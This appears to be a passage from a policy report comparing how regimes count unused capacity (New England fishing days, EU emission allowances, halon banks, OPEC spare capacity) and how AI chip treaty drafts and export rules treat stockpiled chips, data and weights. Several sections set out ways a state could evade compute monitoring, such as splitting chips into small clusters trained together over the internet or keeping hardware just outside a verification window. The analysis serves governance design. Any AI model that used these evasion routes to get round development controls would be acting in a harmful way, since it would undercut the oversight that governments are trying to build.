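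Owners could also lease A days to one another for a year, which risked bringing unused days back into use. NMFS expected this and says it allowed for it when setting the number of A days. It also banned leases from the 68 permits with no boat attached, which had 1,482 A days between them, but an owner could get round the ban by putting the permit on another boat.

NMFS estimated that the reform would reduce the days actually fished by 39% to 50%. That was not enough, and in 2006 the agency began charging many boats more than one day for each day they fished, to cut catches immediately (NMFS's *Fisheries of the Northeastern United States; Northeast Multispecies Fishery; Emergency Secretarial Action*). NMFS later proposed catch limits and a bigger role for sectors, groups of fishermen who manage a share of the catch together. The Conservation Law Foundation, an environmental group, says the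 fishery was on the brink of collapse by the time it moved to sectors in 2010 (CLF's *Fishing for a Future* (2022)).

This doesn't mean that the freeze failed, because freezing latent effort could stop the fleet from growing back but couldn't make the active boats catch less. In 2004 active boats were already overfishing 8 of the 19 groundfish stocks, and a limit on days doesn't limit how many fish a boat catches in a day. NMFS had rejected catch limits for most stocks because it feared that boats would race one another to fill them.

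Owners who had held back from fishing did worst. One objector complained that basing a sector's share on its members' catches in a particular five-year period would shut out boats with no recent catches. NMFS agreed that those boats could not form a sector, but replied that letting inactive boats back in might increase the fleet's capacity. That is reasonable if the aim is to remove unused capacity, but catch records don't distinguish an owner who stayed in port to spare the fish from one who had found a better job. NMFS made one exception, allowing owners whose boats had spent time on research to ask for more fishing days.

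### Banked emission allowances

The EU Emissions Trading System limits greenhouse gas emissions from power stations, factories, ships and aircraft. A company must hand in one allowance for each tonne it emits. It gets allowances free or buys them at auction, and it can save any it doesn't need for later. Companies carried over about 1.75 billion unused allowances from the 2008–2012 period.

Banking unused allowances makes sense for carbon dioxide because the damage depends mainly on total emissions over many years. A tonne that a company saves this year and emits five years later does nearly the same harm as a tonne emitted now. Fishing is different because a burst at the wrong moment can wreck a stock even if the average catch over many years is low.

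A large bank of unused allowances makes allowances cheap, so companies have little reason to invest in cleaner equipment. The price was well below €10 a tonne in 2015, when the EU decided to create a Market Stability Reserve (Budín 2026, *EU ETS allowance surplus falls, but over 190 million to be withdrawn*). The reserve has operated since 2019. Each year the Commission calculates the surplus by subtracting demand (verified emissions plus some cancelled allowances) from all the allowances supplied. The result determines how many allowances governments auction over the 12 months from September.

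| Surplus at the end of the year | Effect on auctions |
|---|---|
| Above 1,096 million | 24% of the surplus goes into the reserve instead |
| 833 million to 1,096 million | The amount above 833 million goes into the reserve instead |
| 400 million to 833 million | None |
| Below 400 million | The reserve releases 100 million for sale |

At the end of 2025, the surplus was 1,023 million allowances, according to the European Commission's *Publication of the total number of allowances in circulation in 2025* (2026). Supply was 20,593 million and demand 19,569 million. The reserve therefore takes in about 190 million allowances between September 2026 and August 2027. A year earlier, the surplus was 1,148 million and the reserve took in 24% of it, or 276 million. Carbon Pulse's *EU’s Market Stability Reserve to withdraw another 190.5 mln allowances from ETS* (2026) reports that the 2025 surplus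 was the first to fall below this threshold.

The 24% rule and the subtraction rule both give 263 million allowances at a surplus of 1,096 million, so a small change in the surplus near that level has only a small effect. The change is more abrupt at the lower end, where the reserve releases either 100 million allowances or none.

The reserve leaves companies' banked allowances untouched, and those allowances probably become more valuable as auctions shrink. Governments have fewer allowances to sell, and companies with none banked pay more. This is almost the reverse of the New England rule, under which the burden fell on the owners of unused rights.

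Current law also permanently cancels any withdrawn allowances in the reserve beyond the first 400 million, which removed about 270 million at the start of 2025. In April 2026 the Commission proposed ending these cancellations. The reserve could then grow into a much larger stock that governments might one day sell.

Surplus allowances are hard to measure even in a system that tracks every allowance electronically. The market analyst Sorhus (2025) points out that the official figure is not the "real" oversupply, partly because of how it treats airlines' demand before 2024. The figure also includes 37 million allowances that governments cancelled to meet other climate targets. Companies can't use these, but the European Commission has to count them as in circulation.

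### Halon in old fire extinguishers

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, limits how much of certain chemicals countries produce and trade each year, but leaves most existing stocks alone. It covers halons, which are very good at putting out fires, especially in aircraft and around electronics, but destroy ozone once they escape into the atmosphere.

Under Article 1 of the *Montreal Protocol*, production excludes anything that a country destroys by an approved method, uses up in making other chemicals, or recycles. Consumption has a definition of its own:

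consumption = production + imports − exports

Suppose a country produces 1,000 tonnes of halon in 1993, stores it all and uses it in 2000. Its consumption under the Protocol is 1,000 tonnes in 1993 and zero in 2000. Verdonik and DiNenno, of the consulting firm Hughes Associates, write that some people took "consumption" to mean use, although the Protocol has never restricted the use of halons. The parties also agreed in 1992 to leave trade in recycled and used substances out of the calculation, according to a note from the Global Atmosphere Division.

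The limits on new halon were much tougher. Developed countries had to freeze production and consumption at 1986 levels from 1992 and end both in 1994, as UNEP's *Annex A* sets out. Developing countries had until 2010. Either group could get exemptions for essential uses.

The remaining halon, known as the halon bank, includes what is still in fire-fighting equipment and what owners have recovered and stored. Most recycled halon comes from old systems that owners take out of service. The parties encourage this recycling because it meets remaining needs without new production.

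Letting owners keep and use the halon in the bank was probably the right choice. Halon does no harm while it is sealed in a cylinder, and a ban on using it would have forced owners to replace their fire protection all at once. Once production has stopped, the bank can only shrink, because every discharge uses some up. Chips differ in this respect, because a training run doesn't use them up. The drawback of leaving halon with its owners is that any they don't destroy may eventually leak.

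Exempting existing stocks also gives producers a reason to build them up before a ban. The two-year freeze limited this. In 1992 and 1993, a developed country could produce no more than it had in 1986, so it could add to its stocks only by using less or recycling.

The Protocol is slightly stricter about methyl bromide, a pesticide. Countries that want an exemption to make or import more of it report their existing stocks. In 2012 the United States reported 1,249 tonnes, according to UNEP, while the treaty's technical advisers recommended exemptions totalling only 454 tonnes for 2014. The American stock remained legal, but other countries could reasonably ask why the United States needed more.

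### Oil that could start flowing within 90 days

Members of OPEC, a group of oil-exporting countries, support the price of oil by producing less than they could, often in coordination with Russia and others in a wider group called OPEC+. The output they hold back is spare capacity. An official register can list fishing days and emission allowances, but someone has to estimate what a country's wells could produce.

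For years the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) counted oil output as spare capacity if producers could bring it online within 30 days and sustain it for at least 90. This excluded fields that needed a lot of work first and bursts of production that a country could not keep up.

In December 2025 EIA (2025) replaced this definition with a longer window. It now distinguishes four quantities:

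| Quantity | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Nameplate capacity | All the capacity that a country has installed over time |
| Maximum sustainable capacity | Output that a country could in theory reach within a year if nothing went wrong |
| Effective capacity | Output that it could reach within 90 days and sustain without damaging its fields |
| Surplus capacity | Effective capacity minus actual production, where producers hold it back under an OPEC or OPEC+ agreement |

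EIA doesn't use nameplate capacity in its forecasts because equipment wears out, which makes the figure too high. EIA's December update raised its estimate of OPEC's 2025 capacity by 370,000 barrels a day. Part of that increase came from newer information rather than the longer window.

The wells themselves create more uncertainty than the length of the window. In January 2022 the International Energy Agency, which already used a 90-day window, warned that spare capacity could fall to 2.6 million barrels a day later that year. EIA expected an average of 3.9 million for the whole year, according to The Financial Express' *Oil market faces rocky road* (2022). EIA's 30-day test should give a lower figure than a 90-day one, but its forecast was higher. The forecasts covered different periods, which may explain part of the gap.

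EIA's count of surplus capacity also depends on why a well is idle. It includes capacity idled by voluntary cuts, because a government can reverse them at any time, but not capacity that sanctions, war or accidents have shut down. In 2021 Russia had about 60% of the 1.4 million barrels a day of surplus capacity outside OPEC. By May 2022 EIA put Russia's surplus at zero because of the sanctions that followed its invasion of Ukraine, though much of the equipment was presumably still there.

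A group's spare capacity also depends on which countries belong to it. The United Arab Emirates left OPEC and OPEC+ on 1 May 2026. Leaving did not affect the country's wells, but EIA then cut its forecast of OPEC's spare capacity in 2027 from 3.8 million to 2.5 million barrels a day (Report's *OPEC spare capacity to average 2.5M bpd in 2027, EIA says* (2026)).

Capacity figures can also affect how OPEC members divide their production. Suppose two members can each pump 4 million barrels a day, and they agree to produce 6 million between them in proportion to capacity. Each gets a quota of 3 million. If one of them claims it can pump 5 million, its quota rises to 3.33 million and the other's falls to 2.67 million. Members therefore have an incentive to exaggerate their capacity unless somebody checks it, though actual quotas also depend on politics and on how badly each country needs the money.

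Outsiders therefore have good reason to doubt producers' figures. EIA makes its own estimates because the published figures, and the definitions behind them, may be inconsistent. The most convincing test would be 90 days of production at full capacity, but a country would have to exceed its quota to do this.

### How owners respond to the count

A use-it-or-lose-it rule removes rights that owners have not exercised. This is effective at removing reserves, but it gives owners who expect another round a reason to use more than they need. NMFS avoided much of this problem in 2004 by judging past use on years that had ended two years before the reform took effect. It was less successful with days left over from the 2003 season, which became B days in 2004. The agency conceded that this might encourage owners to fish those days before the change.

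NMFS also warned that fishing rights might again depend on past use. It would credit leased days to the owner who had leased them out, but only if the other boat fished them. An owner who wanted to protect future rights could fish the days or subsidize another boat by leasing them out at a low price, but got no credit for days left unused.

Banking has the opposite effect, because companies that cut emissions early keep their unused allowances. It also leaves those companies holding a reserve they can use at any time. That is tolerable for carbon dioxide but would be dangerous under a cap meant to prevent a single event, since a developer could save up unused computing operations for one enormous training run.

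Baselines are hardest to inflate when the years they cover are already over. The 1986 baseline for halons in developed countries predates the Montreal Protocol, so no one could raise production afterwards to get a higher limit. The baseline for developing countries was 1995 to 1997, which was still in the future when governments signed the Protocol. A country could have raised its later limit by buying more halon in those years. The minimum catch in New England guarded against a similar tactic, in which a boat leaves port mainly to add to its count of days at sea.

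When a country's baseline depends on its capacity, it can get a bigger quota by drilling wells it doesn't need. Independent estimates can catch a country that exaggerates its capacity, but they don't stop this. An early cut-off date for the baseline prevents both, but it penalises newcomers and anyone whose business has grown since.

Time-based definitions avoid some of these problems because they ignore past use and paper claims. But any fixed window imposes a sharp cutoff on a gradual difference. Under a 90-day test, an oil field that needs 100 days to start up does not count as spare capacity. The right window depends on how quickly others can respond, which for oil means finding other supplies or drawing on stocks.

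Producers gain little by manipulating EIA's definition, because EIA's estimates don't set anyone's quota. If a legal limit used the same test, owners would have a reason to keep equipment just outside the window, for instance by leaving the last power cable to a hall of chips unconnected.

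## How do AI rules and treaty proposals treat unused chips?

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) observes that most plans for halting dangerous AI development either limit access to large quantities of advanced chips or monitor their use. A plan that limits access covers Country B's crated chips. A plan that monitors use could ignore them until B plugs them in, but the most detailed treaty draft would supervise them on the same terms as working chips, while letting B keep them all.

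### A treaty draft that counts chips in crates

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that wants to prevent the development of superintelligence until it is safe. Their draft would set up a coalition led by the United States and China. A technical body would run the inspections under an Executive Council, whose first members would be the two countries. Each member could veto the technical body's decisions. The draft contains four main numbers, which Scher and colleagues call guesses that need further study.

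| Limit | What it applies to | What follows above it |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | One training run | Advance report, written approval from US and Chinese inspectors, approved techniques only |
| 10^23 FLOP | Further training of an existing model | Ban |
| 10^24 FLOP | One training run | Ban |
| 16 H100-equivalents, or the memory of 16 H100s | One group of chips | Declared site with monitoring |

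The limits on training cap how much computing is used. The technical body could make exceptions for purposes such as medical technology and self-driving cars, even above 10^24 FLOP. Only the last limit affects unused chips. The draft calls a group of chips above that limit a covered chip cluster. Chips belong to the same cluster if they share a location, if the connections between their machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they are networked to work on the same job.

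Any one of these tests is enough, so chips in the same place count even if nobody has connected them. The draft is therefore stricter about stockpiles than the 2023 US executive order, which covered only machines on a fast network. Country B's 90,000 crated chips share a warehouse, so they would be a covered cluster. The definition refers to "effective" computing capacity, which the draft calculates by adding up the ratings of the individual chips. Crating a chip doesn't change its rating, so B would probably fail if it argued that its crated chips have no effective capacity.

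The rating is called total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second × bits per number

The factor of 2 is there because each step consists of one multiplication and one addition. An H100 performs 989 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, so its TPP is 989 × 16 = 15,824. At 8 bits it performs about twice as many operations on numbers half as long, so its TPP hardly changes. The draft thus avoids the ambiguity about precision in the US order. For training runs, it similarly counts either the actual operations or the equivalent number at 16 bits, whichever is higher.

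Broken and surplus chips also count in full. Under Article V, owners must treat broken, defective and decommissioned chips as working ones until the technical body certifies their destruction, and they may not salvage or resell the parts without permission. The CFE Treaty let each country exclude a small number of decommissioned weapons from the count, but this draft has no such allowance. That seems sensible for chips, since an outsider can't easily tell a broken chip from a working one that its owner wants to leave uncounted.

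### Why the definition now includes memory

The original definition counted only computing speed. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes how a party could have exploited this by secretly splitting thousands of chips into groups, each below 16 H100-equivalents, and training one model across all of them over the internet. The draft already banned this, because it treated chips working together on a job as a cluster wherever they were. But if inspectors found one group, its owner could deny any connection with the rest.

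In this kind of training, each group of chips typically works on a different part of the data and needs enough memory for its share of the model. An evader would therefore look for chips with a lot of memory relative to their speed. A group of these chips could count as small under the speed test alone but still hold a very large model. The revised definition also covers any group with more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory, the amount in 16 H100s.

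The effect depends on the chip. The H200 is about as fast as the H100 but has 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80. The H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, has about 15% of the H100's speed but 96 gigabytes of memory.

| Chip | Largest unmonitored group, speed test alone | Memory in that group | Largest unmonitored group, both tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 16 | 1,280 GB | 16 |
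| H200 | 16 | 2,256 GB | 9 |
| H20 | 106 | 10,176 GB | 13 |

Training commonly takes about 16 bytes of memory for each of a model's weights. At that rate, 106 H20s have enough memory to train a model with more than 600 billion weights, while 13 have enough for one with fewer than 80 billion. An evader could split a larger model across several groups of chips, but the groups would have to exchange more data over slow connections.

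MIRI estimates that the memory test would nearly double the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model this way and require five times as many groups. The estimate comes from a simulator that extrapolates from published experiments to sizes nobody has tried, and MIRI released it ahead of the full research report. MIRI's claim that the change closes the loophole is too strong, because a state that badly wanted the model might well pay nearly twice as much. Hiding five times as many sites is probably the greater obstacle, since each one needs technicians who could report it.

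### What Country B would have to do

If both countries joined the agreement, B would have 120 days after it took effect to declare the warehouse or move the chips to a declared site. The site would have to be open to physical inspection, which might mean that a team could reach it from an international airport within 12 hours. The register would list the type, number and location of B's chips, their serial numbers where available, and how they were connected.

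B would also have to give 14 days' notice before moving any chips and wait for approval. The CFE Treaty required notice before tanks left storage, but not permission. A transfer rule would not delay the use of chips already in a data centre. B could install its spare chips in a declared hall, with permission, leave them switched off, and later use them for a forbidden run without moving them again.

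The draft lets groups of up to 16 H100s stay outside declared sites, but it forbids a party to break up a cluster to escape the rule, or to rotate small groups among sites to defeat monitoring. B therefore could not legally split its 90,000 chips among 5,625 places. A company that had always owned 16 H100s could keep them where they were, so whether 16 chips at an undeclared site were legal could depend on how they got there.

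Owners would keep their chips. A large data centre could stay where it was and remain privately owned, while the owner of a smaller cluster might have to move it to a larger site and use it remotely. Scher and colleagues note that customers of cloud companies already use chips remotely. They concede that the coalition might need to build more data centre space for the chips it moved, which would be hard to do in 120 days.

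The drafters also consider a phased version, in which parties would declare sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first ten days, those with more than 10,000 in the next 30, and smaller ones later. This would give inspectors time to prepare, but also give governments more time to hide chips. Neither version counts chips as of a date before the agreement takes effect, a precaution that could have helped with the Soviet tanks beyond the Urals. The drafters instead rely on tracing existing chips and bringing almost every country into the agreement.

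### Chips that the authority cannot check

Under Article VII, owners would have to accept continuous monitoring of how they used their declared chips. If the technical body decided that its methods could not adequately verify how some chips were used, the owner would have to switch them off, and inspectors would keep checking that they stayed off. The shutdown duty depends on what the body can verify, so it could apply to a busy inference centre whose owner had done nothing wrong.

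Switching chips off stops a violation but leaves the chips available for another. Suppose the technical body lost confidence in its monitoring of a site with 100,000 H100s, and the owner switched them off as required. The chips would be idle but still installed and connected. If someone switched them back on for a forbidden run, the run could pass 10^24 FLOP in about seven hours at 40% utilisation. The duty to switch chips off would therefore turn working chips into a reserve, and the other parties would have to trust that inspectors could raise the alarm very quickly.

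The reserve could exist for years. Scher and colleagues think secure monitoring built into chips is probably two to five years away, though adding it to existing chips might take only one or two years if the authority is already tracking them. Until then, they expect the authority will need either to have inspectors on site or to keep the chips switched off.

The technical body could make chips less useful for training by restricting the bandwidth between them, how many operations they perform per second or what precision they use. It could also require a mechanism that lets the Executive Council disable chips remotely if it can't verify compliance. Some governments might object to giving a council led by two foreign powers this control over their data centres. Another version of the text, *Article VII* on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that argues against building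 superintelligence, allows mechanisms on the chip but does not mention remote deactivation.

The draft counts chips that run inference the same as chips that train models towards the cluster limit, but it allows owners to keep running existing models. Small, unmonitored groups of chips can also run these models, and the size of those groups matters more for inference than for training. A model with a trillion weights needs about 1,000 gigabytes of memory at 8 bits per weight, so it would fit in the 1,280 gigabytes that an owner may keep without monitoring.

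This is acceptable only while running the models is safe. If someone created a catastrophically dangerous model, Barnett writes, governments would also need to monitor inference, including on any small cluster that could run it. They could look for forbidden kinds of work or check that chips ran only approved models. Either way, the exemption for small groups would have to shrink.

The limit of 16 H100-equivalents might have to shrink as algorithms improve. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, an equally protective limit would fall to about five H100-equivalents after one year, two after two years and less than one after three. The head of the technical body could lower the limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it.

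### Control without a ceiling

The draft doesn't limit how many chips a country can have. After declaring all its chips, Country B would still have ten times as many as Country A, and it could buy more, since sales to and within member countries carry a presumption of approval. A would know how many chips B had and where they were, which would be a considerable improvement, but B's breakout time would be as short as before.

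The draft reverses the presumption for countries outside the agreement, which would have trouble buying any AI chips. They could still rent chips in member countries, under the same monitoring as everyone else. Scher and colleagues see this as an incentive to join, because members could own and make chips without facing action from other states.

The technical body would track new chips from production until their owners installed them in a declared cluster, so it would also see manufacturers' unsold stock. If it couldn't track the chips from a factory, the factory would have to stop making them. Koopmanschap and Barten propose the same remedy, with a halt to all new chip production as a last resort. They think a full halt is feasible because so few companies make advanced chips, their memory and the machines that print them. They would control every chip that could contribute to a violation,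 whatever its owner was using it for.

The draft covers stocks of components less clearly. The cluster definition applies to AI chips, so it would not cover a warehouse of memory stacks like those Chinese customers bought in December 2024. The draft would monitor key inputs to chip production, but it leaves the list of inputs and the monitoring methods to an annex that nobody has written.

The rules for chip-making machines would be stricter than those for chips. Any transfer of the machines between members would need the consent of the whole Executive Council. A chip lasts only a few years, but a factory can supply new ones for much longer. Scher and colleagues also worry that a country might join, build up its own chip industry and then leave.

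The closest thing to a ceiling is the optional limit on yearly chip production, which would let owners replace old chips and expand modestly. At the recent growth rate, the world would have 50 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026. If chips lasted five years, replacing them would take 10 million new ones a year, half the total that existed at the end of 2025. The limit would apply to total output, not to any country's share, so B could take most of the new chips unless the Council also divided them up. Both the United States and China would have to agree to the limit.

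The production limit also would not restrict spare factory capacity. Its stated purpose is to prevent the accumulation of "excess chip production capacity", but it restricts only how many chips a factory actually makes. A country could comply by running its factories at half speed, then double production after leaving the agreement.

A national ceiling would offer more protection but be much harder to negotiate. The United States has far more chips than China, so an equal limit would restrict American companies more, while a limit proportional to existing stocks would preserve the American lead. The draft avoids this dispute by leaving the imbalance in place and monitoring both sides. That is a reasonable compromise if monitoring works, but the agreement has few other safeguards if a country with 100,000 ready chips expels the inspectors.

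### Replacing chips that can train

A newer proposal would gradually remove the hardware instead. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, professors at the University of California, Berkeley, call it a "hardwired pause" in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*. Factories would switch from making chips that can train frontier models to making inference-only chips, which run existing models but are impractical for training new ones. Owners would phase out their old chips as the new ones became available. More than two dozen researchers set out the plan in a working paper in early October, according to Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, which interviewed Fithian and Holliday.

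To run a model, a chip only has to pass data through it in one direction, but training also requires working backwards through the model to find out how each weight should change, and then storing the new weights. An inference-only chip restricts these extra operations. The most extreme design builds the approved model's weights into the circuits, where no one can change them. Eichengreen and colleagues write that such chips already exist, but that few customers want them because a better model soon comes along. A pause would remove that drawback.

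The counting rule therefore covers every chip that can be used for training, whether it is training, running inference, switched off or in a crate. It does not cover inference-only chips. Country B would have to register its 90,000 spare chips and eventually give them up, though it could replace them with as many inference-only chips as it wanted.

A hardwired pause is probably the best answer so far to the problem of inference chips. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, a growing AI industry adds to the number of chips that could start a forbidden training run. A hardwired pause would prevent this, as long as the new chips were useless for training. It would also leave a much smaller overhang when it ended.

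How much inference chips could contribute to training would depend on their design. Much of today's training consists of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the results. Producing the attempts is inference, so a party with a few hidden training-capable chips could in principle do most of the work on a large inference fleet and use the hidden chips only to update the weights. Inference chips with fixed weights would prevent this, because the attempts have to come from the latest version of the model. Chips that accept any weights would need a reliable lock restricting them to approved models.

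The old chips would remain a danger for years, because almost every AI chip in the world would be able to train AI models when a pause began, and producing enough replacements would take years. Until then, the authority would have to find the old chips, register them and check that they were not being used for training, much as in the MIRI draft. The professors acknowledge in Mint, which carried the article in English, that countries might not sustain a pause without a complete enough census of existing chips.

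"Phase out" is also ambiguous. If owners destroyed the old chips under supervision, as the INF Treaty required for missiles, the reserve would be gone. If they only put the chips in storage, Country B would have more crates than it started with. The stated purpose is to stop the old chips from fuelling a renewed race, which suggests destruction or something close to it. A few old chips would be kept in what Mint calls scientific preserves, internationally controlled sites where researchers could use them openly for declared work.

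This plan allows much larger training runs than the MIRI draft, so missing chips matter less. Fithian tells Nautilus that training GPT-6 Astra probably took four to six months on more than 100,000 chips. Even if those chips were only as fast as H100s, the run would have used between 4 × 10^26 and 6 × 10^26 FLOP at 40% utilisation, hundreds of times the level at which the MIRI draft bans training. About 80 hidden H100s could exceed that level within a year, while repeating Astra's training in the same time would take roughly 40,000.

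Better algorithms would erode this advantage. The professors say the pause could last a decade or more, depending on how quickly training becomes more efficient. If efficiency tripled each year, training a model like Astra would take almost 60,000 times fewer operations after ten years, and sixteen H100s could do it in about two weeks. A hardwired pause should slow that progress, because researchers would have fewer chips for experiments. But unless it slowed progress a great deal, the authority would need to find even small stores of old chips for the pause to last ten years.

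The plan also lets factories keep using advanced processes and the most advanced printing machines to make inference-only chips. A government that wanted to break out could order companies to switch back. That would take much longer than installing stored H100s, because the new chips would have to go through every stage of production before reaching data centres, and it would be easier to notice. But a country with its own complete supply chain would have a reserve that wouldn't appear in any count of chips, so the plan depends on strict monitoring of chip production.

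### Plans that limit only what companies do

The AI Futures Project published its scenario *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026. Semafor describes the proposed pause between the United States and China as lasting a couple of years, while an essay on the plan gives five. Semafor also mentions some unusual methods of preventing cheating but does not explain how the plan would count chips.

The size of any reserve depends on how long chips accumulate. At the recent growth rate, the stock of chips would be about six times larger after two years, and much larger still after five. Allowing some growth seems to be part of the proposals' appeal. Semafor argues that existing AI could drive years of economic growth if the world built more data centres to run it. Without a rule for the extra chips, that construction would add to the overhang.

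Lifland and colleagues give a simple example of a limit on use in a separate proposal for the United States, published on the same group's blog. As a stopgap, the government could require AI companies to use all of their computing power to run inference for outside customers.

Whether idle chips counted would depend on how the government calculated the percentage of computing used for customer inference. If it divided customer inference by all the computing that took place, idle chips would not affect the result, and a company could stockpile them. If it divided by all the computing power the company owned, any idle chip would put the company below 100%. Machines under repair would then cause a violation, so the rule would need to allow for ordinary idle capacity. The company could keep buying chips under either method.

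In *An International Treaty to Implement a Global Compute Cap for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil propose a treaty whose main provision bans developing AI systems above an agreed threshold of computing resources. A chip counts towards that threshold only when someone uses it to develop a system, so the ban would not cover Country B's crates, idle chips, or chips running inference for customers. The treaty also provides for negotiations on an enforcement agency, which could later deal with stocks of hardware.

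This approach is simpler than the MIRI draft and would interfere less with ordinary business, but it gives other governments less warning. They could not allege a breach while B acquired chips, built data halls and tested its network, because the first violation would come when the forbidden development passed the threshold.

### The rule that counted deliveries

The US AI Diffusion Rule took the opposite approach. It set its limits for middle-tier countries in TPP, the rating that MIRI's draft uses for clusters. From 2025 through 2027, exporters could ship chips with a combined TPP of 790 million to each of these countries under the ordinary allocation:

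790,000,000 / 15,824 ≈ 50,000 H100s

The limit applied to exports, so a chip counted against the allocation whether its buyer installed it, left it idle or stored it. If Country B had been in the middle tier and had tried to import its 90,000 spare chips in those years, they would have totaled about 1.4 billion TPP, nearly twice the allocation.

Some deliveries did not count towards a country's allocation. An exemption for small orders let each recipient get up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s. Thirty recipients that each used the whole exemption would have received slightly more in one year than the country's three-year allocation. Data centre companies could also apply for "verified end user" status, which had its own allowances. Applicants had to submit plans for limiting Chinese equipment in their data centres and supply chains, according to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs*.

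Counting deliveries is easier than counting use or holdings, because a government can do it from export licences and shipping records without sending anyone into a foreign data centre. But it misses chips that were already in the country, smuggled chips, and chips from producers beyond the reach of US law, such as Huawei. The rule therefore limited only what the United States would supply, and a country could use its entire American allocation and still buy as many Chinese chips as it could get.

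The rule also did not aim for a long breakout time. A country that imported the full 50,000 H100s could perform 10^26 operations in 58 days at 40% utilisation. Rhodium Group describes the rule's purpose as preserving the American lead over China and making other countries that wanted advanced AI align with US standards. The rule aimed to block China's access to advanced chips altogether. The Commerce Department dropped the rule just before most of its requirements were due to apply, so there is no record of how importers would have responded to the limits.

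### The schemes compared

| Scheme | Unit | Chip in a crate | Installed chip, switched off | Chip running inference | What must happen to the chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI treaty draft | H100-equivalents and gigabytes of memory in one group | Counts | Counts | Counts | Owners declare groups above the limit, accept monitoring, and switch off chips that inspectors can't verify |
| Hardwired pause | Whether a chip can train frontier models | Counts if it can | Counts if it can | Counts if it can, but inference-only chips are exempt | Owners register training-capable chips and then phase them out |
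| All-inference rule for US companies | Share of computing power | Depends on how the government calculates the share | Depends on how the government calculates the share | Counts as compliance | Companies use them only to serve customers |
| Miotti and Wasil treaty | Computing resources that go into one AI system | Does not count | Does not count | Does not count | Nothing, unless someone uses them for a forbidden system |
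| AI Diffusion Rule, country limits | TPP of exported chips | Counts on export | Counts on export | Counts on export | Exporters stop shipping when the allocation runs out |

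## Should stored data and model weights count as well?

In the breakout formula, chips in reserve raise N, the number of chips a party can put to work, while stored data and weights lower C, the number of operations a forbidden run still needs. A party that needs a tenth of the operations finishes as quickly as one with ten times the chips. Country B could therefore gain as much from the data and weights on a few hard drives as from the chips in its warehouse, and a register of chips would not list the drives.

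### Text, rewritten text and practice tasks

Developers first train language models on huge collections of text, mostly from web pages. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, an experiment published on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, measured how much these collections have improved. The experimenters trained small models on different combinations of training methods and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. At 10^19 FLOP, switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text cut the computing needed by a factor of 12, while switching to the 2025 methods cut it by a factor of 3.7.

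A twelvefold cut in the computing needed would shorten Country A's run from 289 days to 24. But the experiment's largest runs were ten million times smaller than that one, and the experimenters think data quality may matter less for large models, which have capacity to spare for mediocre text. The 2025 collection is also public, so it reduces the computing anyone would need for the forbidden run, and storing a copy gives a party no special advantage.

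Better data may also explain much of what people call algorithmic progress. Epoch AI's best guess in *The least understood driver of AI progress* is that the computing needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year, with a plausible range of 2 to 50 times. It adds that most of the gain might come from data. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that better data has contributed far more than most recent algorithmic improvements. If they are right, a pause that restricted research on algorithms but ignored data would let much of this progress continue.

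Synthetic data are text that a model has written or rewritten. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models to test their usefulness. At the larger data budgets, models trained on one third rewritten web pages and two thirds ordinary ones reached the same skill at predicting unfamiliar text 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on ordinary pages alone. Training on rewritten pages alone was no faster than training on ordinary pages, and training on model-written textbooks alone was worse. The largest model had only 3 billion weights, and the trends suggest that synthetic data help larger models less.

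Rewriting takes little computing power. Kang and colleagues used a model with 7 billion weights and found that bigger models did not necessarily write better training text. At about two operations per weight for each token (a piece of text averaging about four characters), such a model could write a trillion tokens with 1.4 × 10^22 FLOP. Those tokens and two trillion tokens of ordinary text would supply a training run of 10^24 FLOP, where the MIRI draft's ban begins. Writing them would take about 1.4% as much computing as the run itself. Sixteen H100s, which the draft leaves unmonitored, could write the trillion tokens in 25 days at 40% utilisation, or in a few months at the lower utilisation common when models generate text.

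Good synthetic data is harder to get. *BeyondWeb* (2025), whose creators sell data curation, also reports that making it need not take massive computing power, but warns that naive methods bring little benefit and may do harm. A stock of carefully tested synthetic data therefore saves its owner trial and error as well as computing power.

Tasks for reinforcement learning are scarcer than text. Each consists of an instruction, such as to fix a software bug, and an automatic way to mark the result, such as a set of tests. Barber and Denain gathered information from 18 people in the industry, who mostly put the price at $200 to $2,000 per task. Quality control is the main bottleneck, because models find ways to get a high mark without solving the task. Simulated websites for models to practise on cost about $20,000 each, and OpenAI has bought hundreds, according to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments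 and RL for Science*.

A stock of tasks mostly saves preparation time, because training on the tasks still takes a lot of computing. Barber and Denain cite an estimate of $2,400 of computing per task. At $2 an hour, that pays for 1,200 hours on an H100, or about 1.7 × 10^21 FLOP at 40% utilisation. About 60 tasks would use up the 10^23 FLOP that the MIRI draft allows for further training of an existing model. The number of tasks could be several times higher, since chips usually run less efficiently in this kind of training. Even so, a party with 10,000 tasks would run out of permitted computing long before it had used them all. It could also store successful attempts and train another model on them without repeating the search that produced them.

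### Answers from stronger models

Distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, can save a lot of computing. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of the model BERT with only 3% of the computing. DistilBERT dates from 2019 and is tiny by current standards, so its savings may not be typical of frontier models.

Evidence from 2026 is less direct. Anthropic spent over ten times more on computing in 2025 than the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Yet since January 2026 the best models with openly released weights have been about four months behind the best closed ones on Epoch AI's capability index. Distillation could partly explain why the gap is so small, but so could published research and skilled staff.

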